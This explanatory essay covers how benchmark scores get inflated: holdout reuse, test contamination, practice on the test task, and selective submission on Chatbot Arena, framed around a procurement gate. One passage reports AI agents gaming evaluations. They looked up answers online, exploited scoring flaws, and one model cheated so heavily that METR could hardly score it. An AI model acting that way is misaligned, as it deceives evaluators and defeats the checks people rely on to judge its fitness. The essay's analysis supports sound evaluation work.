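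*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lets developers adapt their models as much as they like but limits what they learn about the test set, or holdout. Developers work freely on the training data, while only a program has access to the holdout. In one method, Thresholdout, the program compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the program only confirms that they are, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the program returns a score with random noise added. The method uses ideas from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record, to limit how much each test question affects what developers learn. A holdout of n questions can stay reliable for a number of checks that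 grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the developers overfit grows no faster than n².

In the second method, SparseValidate, a developer can ask whether a model's accuracy on the holdout reaches a certain value and get only a yes or a no. A gate works in almost the same way. If the agency tells a supplier only "fail" until an assistant passes, the supplier learns nothing else between attempts and could have planned the whole series in advance. Twenty failures and a pass are then no worse than testing 21 models fixed beforehand, and with 500 cases the Hoeffding margin rises from 6.1 points to only 8.2. This argument no longer works if the agency also reveals exact scores or shows the supplier which letters were wrong.

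Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, where contestants expect to see numbers. It compares each submission with the same team's previous best:

1. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded.
2. Otherwise it shows the old best score again.

With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 93%, a submission that scores 93.4% still appears as 93%. The coin-toss attack then yields very little, because for most files the attacker learns only that they failed to beat the best score, and every success makes the next one harder. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, compared with √(k/n) for a leaderboard that publishes every score. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can achieve an error of lower order than √(log(k)/n).

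In a simulated attack on 4,000 public questions, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also re-ran a real photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions through a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The ranking hardly changed, and the changes in the top ten were within statistical noise.

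The Ladder has weaknesses. A participant with several accounts gets several chances to collect information, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a guarantee for which the number of test questions must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a new attack on the earlier leaderboard methods and a new method that resists it better. None of these methods can protect a benchmark that anyone can download with its answers, because developers can then score themselves as often as they like.

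### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures without any of these protections. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the effect by retesting a wide range of models on new pictures. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, gathering 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

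Overfitting is the obvious suspect, but the new pictures might also have been harder. Recht and colleagues separate the possible causes with an identity. L_S is a model's error on the old test set S, L_S′ is its error on the new one, and L_D and L_D′ are its true errors on the populations behind them:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is the difference between the populations, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error is about 1 point, far too small to explain the drop.

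To test whether accuracy fell because models had adapted to the old pictures or because the new pictures were harder, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer designs had benefited from more years of tuning on the old pictures, so they should have lost the most if that tuning caused the drop. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points, while the best model fell by 10.7. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. The ranking also stayed largely the same. The top ImageNet model fell to third, but its accuracy matched the new leader's to one decimal place. Recht and colleagues concede that adaptation could have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which their comparison would not detect.

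They found more direct evidence that the choice of pictures mattered. Online workers had judged whether each picture showed the object in its label, and the researchers built three test sets from the same pool, with different levels of agreement among the workers. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the first set, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third, which had the pictures that workers agreed on most. All three contained correctly labelled pictures. If a buyer had demanded 80% accuracy on "ImageNet-style photographs", the best model would have passed or failed depending on the level of worker agreement used to choose the pictures.

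The main new test set was harder than the original, although it was meant to match it in worker agreement. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to a regressional Goodhart error. Recht and colleagues had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who accepted them, but this share was noisy because only about ten workers judged each picture. The new candidates came from a pool with many doubtful pictures, so a candidate's high share was more likely to be due to chance than the same share for an original picture. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. Overfitting may account for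 some of that remainder, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the drop.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the matching problem by studying 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle normally splits each contest's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, and their private scores decide the winner. Since both parts come from the same population, a public score much higher than the private one suggests overfitting.

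Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In the most popular contest judged by accuracy, which drew more than 35,000 submissions, public and private scores were close even among the top tenth of submissions. The gaps among top submissions were wider in some other contests, but typically about 1 point or less. The contests with large gaps mostly had tiny test sets or splits that weren't random. One had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, a more extreme form of the household problem. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, which is about 50 times the size of GPQA-Diamond.

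The Kaggle result is less reassuring for a gate than for research. Kaggle contestants gain nothing by overfitting to the public score, because the prize depends on the private score, whereas the agency's supplier would win the contract on the same score it had been tuning its system to raise.

### Why rankings survived, and why they may not now

Researchers have offered several explanations for the lack of overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that scientists unknowingly behave like the Ladder. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the test set from the models that don't.

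Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and recorded how often both were right or both were wrong about a picture. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing a thousand very similar models gives far fewer chances of a lucky high score than testing a thousand different ones. The number of possible answers may matter too. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), overfitting becomes harder as the number of answer classes grows, so the yes/no test in the coin-toss attack is unusually easy to overfit compared with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several.

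Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He means that researchers broke the statisticians' rules and the field advanced anyway. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that rankings carry over better than scores. The ImageNet replication fits this view, since accuracy fell ten points but the order of the models stayed almost the same. Koyejo makes a related point in *Compass and certificate*, that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use, but a release or procurement gate uses the score as that certification.

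Some of the conditions that kept the rankings stable no longer hold for language models. ImageNet teams mostly trained on the same pictures, so a higher score usually meant a better design, and the shared data helped make the models alike. Language model developers each choose their own mixture of web text and other data, so Hardt worries that a worse but better-prepared model may rank higher. This could happen even if the model had never seen a test question. The image and Kaggle replications can't rule this out, because they measured the effect of reusing a test set instead.

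Popular language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which Hardt compares to an election with the tasks as voters. He argues that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes. A buyer therefore has to trade off broad coverage against a stable ranking of suppliers.

To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on material for the task before the test, which should make the ranking fairer. But the agency will send letters from the assistant as the supplier sells it, and it could not learn from a test of a specially trained version how many of those letters will be wrong.

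## How does training on a known test raise the score?

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of its training text. If the text contains a test question followed by its answer, training makes the model more likely to give that answer when it sees the question again. The model can then get the question right on a test without being able to work it out. Training on reworded test questions, or on similar ones, can also raise the score less directly. Many developers consider practice on similar questions fair.

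### Copies, rewordings and imitations

Verbatim copies mostly get into training data by accident. Researchers publish benchmarks on the web, other people quote the questions in papers and forum threads, and developers pick up those pages when they collect web text for training. The answers to SWE-bench are online too, because the repairs are part of public code. If the benefits agency posted its 500 cases and the correct letters on a tender page, a supplier could collect them without noticing. Researchers agree that this is contamination, whether or not anyone intended it.

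Developers usually look for copies of test questions by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. This search misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for passages that mean the same as a test question but use different words, and found them for 78% of the problems in a benchmark from CodeForces, a programming contest website. A word search also misses translations, since the German version of an English question shares hardly any words with it.

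Some of those matches may be coincidences, because contest authors reuse classic puzzles. A problem about finding the shortest route through a network could appear in training data many times without anyone having copied the test. It's debatable whether this overlap counts as contamination, but it matters to a buyer whose own problems are less familiar than the test's.

Developers also produce synthetic training data, often by having a language model rewrite existing questions. Many benchmarks come with a separate set of training questions, and developers commonly rewrite these. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes adding paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks to the data for the model Soofi S. It points to similar material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. If developers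 rewrite the test questions instead, the training data is contaminated, however much the wording changes.

Some training falls in a grey area in between. A supplier could look at the 35 cases its assistant got wrong, have a language model invent a thousand cases with the same difficulties, and train on those. The training data would contain no test cases, but the supplier would have chosen all of it by looking at the test. The assistant might really get better at such letters, but its score would still overstate its general accuracy because it would have had extra training on the difficulties that happened to be in the sample.

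An AI agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's logs and found successes that depended on this in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a security benchmark, and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. In a separate count, they found successes that came from exploiting flaws in the scoring in at least 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs and 4.8% of those for an internal version of CVE-Bench, another security test. These counts are from November 2025 and may be too low for newer models. Frischholz reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol* (July 2026) that the evaluation organisation METR could hardly score that OpenAI model because it cheated so much.

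### How much a leaked test is worth

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a test leak is to cause one on purpose. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

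Each model was trained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest. The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so one copy made up about 0.02% of the largest model's training data, and 100 copies made up about 2%.

Training on up to 10 copies of the test made little difference to the scores. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and with the most copies the models got nearly every question right. The same number of copies also raised larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores.

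Schaeffer and colleagues then changed the problems, either rewording them with the same numbers or keeping the wording and changing the numbers, and the gains disappeared. Even after training on 3,162 copies, the largest model solved only 2 of 5,000 reworded problems (0.04%). It had memorised the text of the solutions but could not apply them to the changed problems.

That result may not carry over to large models. The models in the experiment solved almost no MATH problems without a leak, so a little real learning could easily have gone unnoticed. A model that already understands algebra might learn the method in a leaked solution as well as the wording.

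The experiment also measured loss, a number that falls as a model gives the correct solutions a higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss with a scaling law, a formula that relates it to the amount of computation used in training:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here C is the amount of computation and R is the number of copies of the test. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. E was 3.594 without any copies and 0.035 with 316. A single copy brought almost every model below 3.594, so if the formula's assumptions hold, one copy of the test lowered the loss more than unlimited training on clean text would. Extrapolating from such small models to unlimited computation is quite speculative. Regardless of the extrapolation, a single copy clearly changed the probabilities, though it took dozens more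 to change the score. An evaluator who can see the probabilities may therefore be able to detect a leak that is still too weak to affect the score.

Later training can weaken the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. In the heavily contaminated models, the loss on MATH rose as training continued, which suggests they were forgetting the test. In the lightly contaminated ones it kept falling, because the extra training improved them in general. The number of copies of the test that separated the two groups fell from 32 for the smallest model to 1 for the model with 93 million parameters. Bordt and colleagues had reported in 2025 that extra training also weakens contamination on multiple-choice tests.

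Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected material, had mixed effects. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training problems, the loss on the test fell for models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of it and rose for those trained on more. They suspect that the contaminated models learned some mathematics but forgot more of the memorised solutions. In a 2025 experiment by Kocyigit, such fine-tuning did improve test results, but the test had leaked late in training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had spread the copies throughout. A model has presumably forgotten less of a test it was trained on shortly before release.

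The score also depends on the settings used in the test. Schaeffer and colleagues first had their models always choose the most probable next word, which favours reciting memorised text. They then raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random. At a temperature of 1, models trained on 1,000 copies of the test scored about a fortieth of what they had scored before, no better than clean models. One unexpected word can lead a model away from a memorised solution, and a long solution offers more chances for that. A contaminated model could therefore reach its published score at one setting and lose the advantage in a product that uses another.

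### Soofi S and the GPQA questions

In July 2026 a leak of this kind came to light in Soofi S, a model built for practical use. A German consortium funded by the federal economics ministry had trained it to work in German and English, and its report addresses readers deciding which model to deploy. Soofi S scored 43.4% on GPQA-Diamond, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has exactly the same architecture but different training data, scored 33.8%. The team described the model's graduate-level science as particularly strong and credited this mostly to the reasoning material used late in its training.

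That later part also contained the paraphrased questions from 25 benchmarks, including lightly reworded versions of GPQA's test questions in both English and German. According to an outside critic, the model went through them ten times. Droste and colleagues disclosed the leak in a revised report. They had meant to use only training questions, which their software identified by the name of the file section. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it stores the whole test in a section called "train".

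The revised report puts the rise in the GPQA score at 11 points, from 32.3% to 43.4%, and withdraws the affected results. On the 198-question test, that is an increase from 64 correct answers to 86. Nemotron's score of 33.8% suggests that the leak accounts for most of the increase, although the two models' training data also differed in other ways. The score had also made up a fifth of the "capability index" in the report's opening chart, so the mistake affected the summary a busy buyer would most likely read.

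The model was still far from having memorized the test. A score of 32.3% leaves 134 questions without a correct answer, and the net gain was only 22, or about one in six of those. The hypothetical assistant that got all 300 leaked benefits cases right was an extreme example.

In the MATH experiment, 10 copies of the test had almost no effect on the score, while about ten passes over GPQA seem to have raised Soofi S's score by around 11 points. Soofi S has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest model in that experiment, and it was trained on the questions towards the end of its training. GPQA is also multiple choice, so a model only has to pick the right option, while MATH requires a whole solution. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain, and nobody has measured their effects separately.

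Droste and colleagues now check every source against a list of permitted sections, taken from each benchmark's original publication. This check would have prevented the leak. They also search the final training data for word sequences that overlap with their tests, but that search might not have prevented it, because the questions were reworded and half of the problem was in German.

The team deserves some credit for the discovery because it had published an unusually detailed account of its training data that outsiders could check. A company that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without ever finding out.

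An independent rerun of the test would not have exposed the leak either, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it whoever runs the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own results and found that most matched closely. This is good evidence that developers rarely make up their scores, but it does not rule out memorised answers.

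A leak can raise the scores of the best models on this test only slightly. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions, and the company has stopped updating the leaderboard because scores are so close to the maximum. Smaller and cheaper models like Soofi S, which public bodies may well consider, have more to gain.

### Practice without a leak

A developer can raise a score substantially without using any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. Training on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, is similar.

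They compared 56 base models, which are models that developers have not yet tuned to act as assistants. Some developers had trained theirs before November 2023, and others after that date, when technical reports began to mention these practices. To separate preparation from sheer size, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. A model does no better than guessing until log C passes cₑ, after which its accuracy grows at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. θ, the quantity of interest, is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

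The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both leads fell to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

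To test whether the newer models had simply memorised MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the format of several tests. In the "cloze" format, the prompt leaves out the answer options, and the evaluator checks which one the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. In the lettered format, the prompt lists options A to D, and the model must pick one.

| Test | Format | Lead of newer models (points) | Lead after equal practice (points) |
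|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Lettered | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Cloze | 0.8 | – |
| ARC (school science) | Lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC | Cloze | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Cloze | 1.2 | – |

The newer models led only when they had to answer by choosing a letter. Their 12-point lead on ARC disappeared without the letters, which memorised MMLU answers could not explain. The newer models had become better at multiple choice, but there was little sign that they knew more.

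Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the newer models' lead by giving the extra practice only to the older models. The practised versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than unpractised copies of the same models, slightly more than the newer models' lead. This makes it less likely that some other change after November 2023 was responsible. They estimate that accounting for practice reduces the apparent progress on MMLU since that date, for a given amount of computation, to about a sixth of its size.

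Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task malpractice. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, but the organisers never banned the practice, and it became a normal part of an athlete's preparation. The researchers think that nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, which is why Hardt proposes giving all models equal practice.

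Equal practice can hide real differences, though. If two pupils finish the same maths course at the same level, one may still have known more at the start. The 19-point lead on GSM8K came at least partly from practice at solving maths problems, which can reasonably be called learning maths. The experiment shows that an older model could close the gap with little training, but it doesn't show that the original difference in ability wasn't real.

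For a buyer, practice is legitimate preparation if it improves the assistant at tasks it will face in use. Claimants won't send the benefits agency multiple-choice questions, so skill at that format is worth nothing to the agency. A supplier that trains its assistant on thousands of benefits letters from other agencies is doing what the agency would want. If another supplier trains its assistant to mention facts in whatever order the scoring software recognises most easily, the score rises but the letters get no clearer. Neither supplier has used a test case, so a rule against contamination would permit both.

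### Detecting a leak

The most obvious check is to compare the training data with the test, but few people outside the developer can see that data. A thorough comparison is possible when there is little data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, almost 5 million pairs, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing. This is much harder with trillions of words of web text, so developers typically match words instead. Someone also has to decide how similar two tasks can be before they count as the same, and a developer with a good score has little reason to be strict.

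Some benchmarks include a canary string, a long random code that occurs nowhere else. Developers can remove any web page that contains the code from their training data. An outsider can also give a finished model the beginning of the code and see if it supplies the rest, which would be practically impossible unless the code had been in the training data. But canary strings only work on copies that include the code. People who quote a question in a forum seldom include it, and software that extracts and rewords the questions leaves it out. A model that knows the code might also never have seen the test questions, because some pages contain the code without them.

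An order test needs no training data, but it does need the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should find the published order no more probable than any other. The evaluator shuffles the questions m times and counts the number of shuffles, b, that the model finds at least as probable as the published order. For a clean model, the chance of a result this extreme is at most:

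p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to any of 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01, which is strong evidence that the benchmark file was in the training data. This comparison doesn't measure how much the leak raised the score. It also fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if they appeared in the training data only scattered across many web pages. Many commercial suppliers don't reveal the probabilities it requires.

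Likelihood tests apply the same probabilities to individual questions. If a model gives the exact wording of a question a surprisingly high probability, the question may have been in its training data, or it may just be phrased in a very ordinary way. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Hayes and colleagues, who found that such methods level off at a score of about 0.69. This means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strong effect of a single copy of MATH suggests that a whole test may be easier to detect than a single question, perhaps because competition problems look different from ordinary web text.

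Any buyer can check a model by changing the questions, since this requires only the model's answers. The agency could alter the names, dates and amounts in its 500 cases and see if the error rate rises. It would have to change the facts, not just the wording, because the advantage that a model like Soofi S gets from training on paraphrases may carry over to new ones. The changes must not make the cases harder, or honest suppliers will lose marks too.

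The most convincing check is a new test of the same kind and difficulty, like the one researchers built for ImageNet. In 2024 a team built one for GSM8K. OpenAI had published the benchmark's 8,500 problems in 2021, and by June 2024 the top models were scoring over 95%. The team had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. It matched these to the old problems in features such as the number of solution steps.

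Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. In several model families, models of nearly every size did worse on GSM1k. On tests of this length, a model with 80% accuracy could show a gap of about 3 points by chance, so chance doesn't explain the largest gaps. The best models showed little or no drop, and all the models could solve many problems they had never seen.

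Models that more readily reproduced the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps between their scores on GSM8K and on the new problems, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation is therefore part of the explanation, but it left much of the variation unexplained. Some models may have trained on close imitations of GSM8K that helped less with the new problems.

A parallel test such as GSM1k can't detect practice on the type of task being tested, because a model that has practised grade-school maths will do better on GSM1k as well. Parallel tests are also expensive to write, and developers can train on them too unless a third party keeps them secret.

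Even a small parallel test could be worth running for the benefits agency. The contaminated assistant described earlier could be expected to pass the 500-case test with 24 errors (4.8%), but to make the same number of errors on just 200 new cases (12%).

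## How did selective submission raise scores on Chatbot Arena?

A developer can raise its score on Chatbot Arena, the website where people vote for the better of two answers, by selective submission, which means testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This works even though visitors add new questions every day, which should make the leaderboard hard to cheat because developers can't train on questions that nobody has written yet.

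The Arena's scores are very influential, even though no rule requires anyone to use them. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that people were using the scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

### How votes become points

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, which the website picks and labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask further questions before voting for A, for B, for a tie, or against both. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

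The Arena can't rank models by their share of wins, because some face weaker opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from the results of their matches. Each model gets a score R, and, leaving ties aside, the method assumes that:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The predicted result depends only on the gap between the two scores:

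| Gap in points | Votes for the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Scoring 10 points higher can move a model up a place or two on a crowded leaderboard, but voters would still prefer the lower-scoring model nearly half the time.

The formula is less accurate for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the error matters more to a customer deciding whether to upgrade than to one comparing suppliers.

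### Luck from repeated tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the main critique of the Arena, gives the standard error of an Arena score as about 347/√n points after n votes, for a model whose matches are close to even. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

Suppose a developer submits N versions of a model that are all equally good, and publishes only the highest score. If φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the chance that a single score is less than x standard errors above the true value is Φ(x). Each version collects its own votes, so the chance that all N scores stay below that level is Φ(x)^N. The highest score is then, on average, this many standard errors too high:

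E[max] = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

For 27 versions the answer is about 2.0. In points, the developer gains this much from luck alone:

| Versions tested | Standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The Arena's organisers don't dispute that selective submission raises scores. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published by the organisers under their then name, LMArena, puts the gain from 50 tests with 3,000 votes at about 11 points. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the same case, but their approximation, √(2 ln N), overstates the average maximum. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on how much luck adds to a score.

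A gain of 13 points would change fewer than 2 votes in 100, which no customer would notice. But luck of this size can determine whether a product meets a required score. Suppose a supplier has 27 versions of its letter-writing assistant, each of which gets 7% of letters wrong, and the benefits agency lets it test each version on a different set of 500 new cases. Any one version has about a 4% chance of meeting the 5% error limit by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 70%, and the supplier would report only that one.

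### Luck or a better model?

A developer's versions usually differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is probably also better than average. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, noise adds a standard deviation of 6.3 points, making the combined standard deviation √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 42 points above the average one. The formula for regressional Goodhart divides this gain in proportion to variance, so 400/440 of it, or about 38 points, reflects real differences in quality, and only about 4 points are luck.

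Singh and colleagues describe the entire gain as bias and point out that most of it remains no matter how many people vote. LMArena answers that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. LMArena is right about the arithmetic. If the developer releases the winning version, its users get answers that Arena voters actually prefer.

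The comparison with other developers can still be unfair. At the end of development, a company typically has several candidates, each slightly better at different things. A company that can test them all on the Arena will release the one voters like most, while a rival with one submission has to guess which of its candidates that would be. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one this way. "Better" also means only that the Arena's visitors liked the answers more. The agency's claimants certainly have different questions and might have different tastes.

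### How Singh and colleagues uncovered the private tests

Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles (the Arena's term for matches) and 243 public models from 42 developers. Their main analysis covers January 2024 to April 2025.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had an interest in the outcome because its language models compete on the Arena. The other five came from universities and a non-profit institute. In November 2024, Cohere asked the organisers about one of its models, which seemed to appear in few battles, and learned in those discussions that some developers were testing several versions privately. The authors disclose all of this.

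The Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to look for them on the live site. From January to March 2025, their program started about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models to identify themselves. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these battles shouldn't have affected the rankings. The researchers identified 64 private models from ten organisations and found 14 more that they couldn't trace.

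Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, under code names such as "goose" and "deep-inertia". It had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon had 7. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta but still gives the figure of 27.

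These counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its maker. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The three months also came just before Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily before their own launches. LMArena's *Two Year Celebration* reports that by its second anniversary in 2025 the Arena had evaluated over 400 public models and run over 300 pre-release tests, which suggests that private testing was routine.

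The two sides disagree about whether the rules openly allowed this. Singh and colleagues describe an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the Arena, did publish such rules. But LMArena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing wording was unclear.

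LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count six, and say that Cohere launched its private versions for their study and had never tested privately before. As LMArena argues, developers may submit different numbers of models under the same rules. But they can use private testing only if they know it is available, and Cohere learned that by asking.

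### How many points did it add?

Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private models, so they ran two small experiments with Cohere's models. In the first, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena complained that the critique had left out the margins of error, which now appear in the paper. The margins are roughly 20 points either way for both copies, so the two score ranges overlap heavily. If these are 95% margins, two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points, and a difference of 17 is not unusual. LMArena concluded that the scores agreed within the expected noise, while Singh and colleagues concluded that a developer could gain four places by submitting the same model twice. Both conclusions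 are true, and together they suggest that leaderboard places meant little.

The second experiment used two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the answers. Two versions are too few to estimate how much a developer usually gains.

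*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a simulation, but its two results are hard to reconcile. A summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20, even though more versions should produce a larger gain. The 50-point figure is safer to quote because the appendix describing the simulation repeats it.

Even that figure depends on an assumption about how much the versions differ. By the formula above, gaining 50 points from 20 versions requires their true scores to have a standard deviation of about 26 points, while gaining 100 points from 10 versions requires about 65. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that nothing in the Arena's data determined it. The objection is fair, but LMArena's own figure of 11 points includes only the gain from luck and leaves out real differences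 between versions.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the noise by resampling 4,676 Arena matches. The expected gain from submitting 27 versions was 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on the configuration. The noise is larger in this sample than on the live leaderboard because each model has far fewer votes than the leaderboard's median at launch of 3,464 votes.

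A developer that tests 27 versions with a few thousand votes each can expect roughly a dozen points from luck, plus a real gain that might be several times as large. The real gain depends on how much the versions differ, which only the developer and the Arena's organisers can see.

### Who gets the questions?

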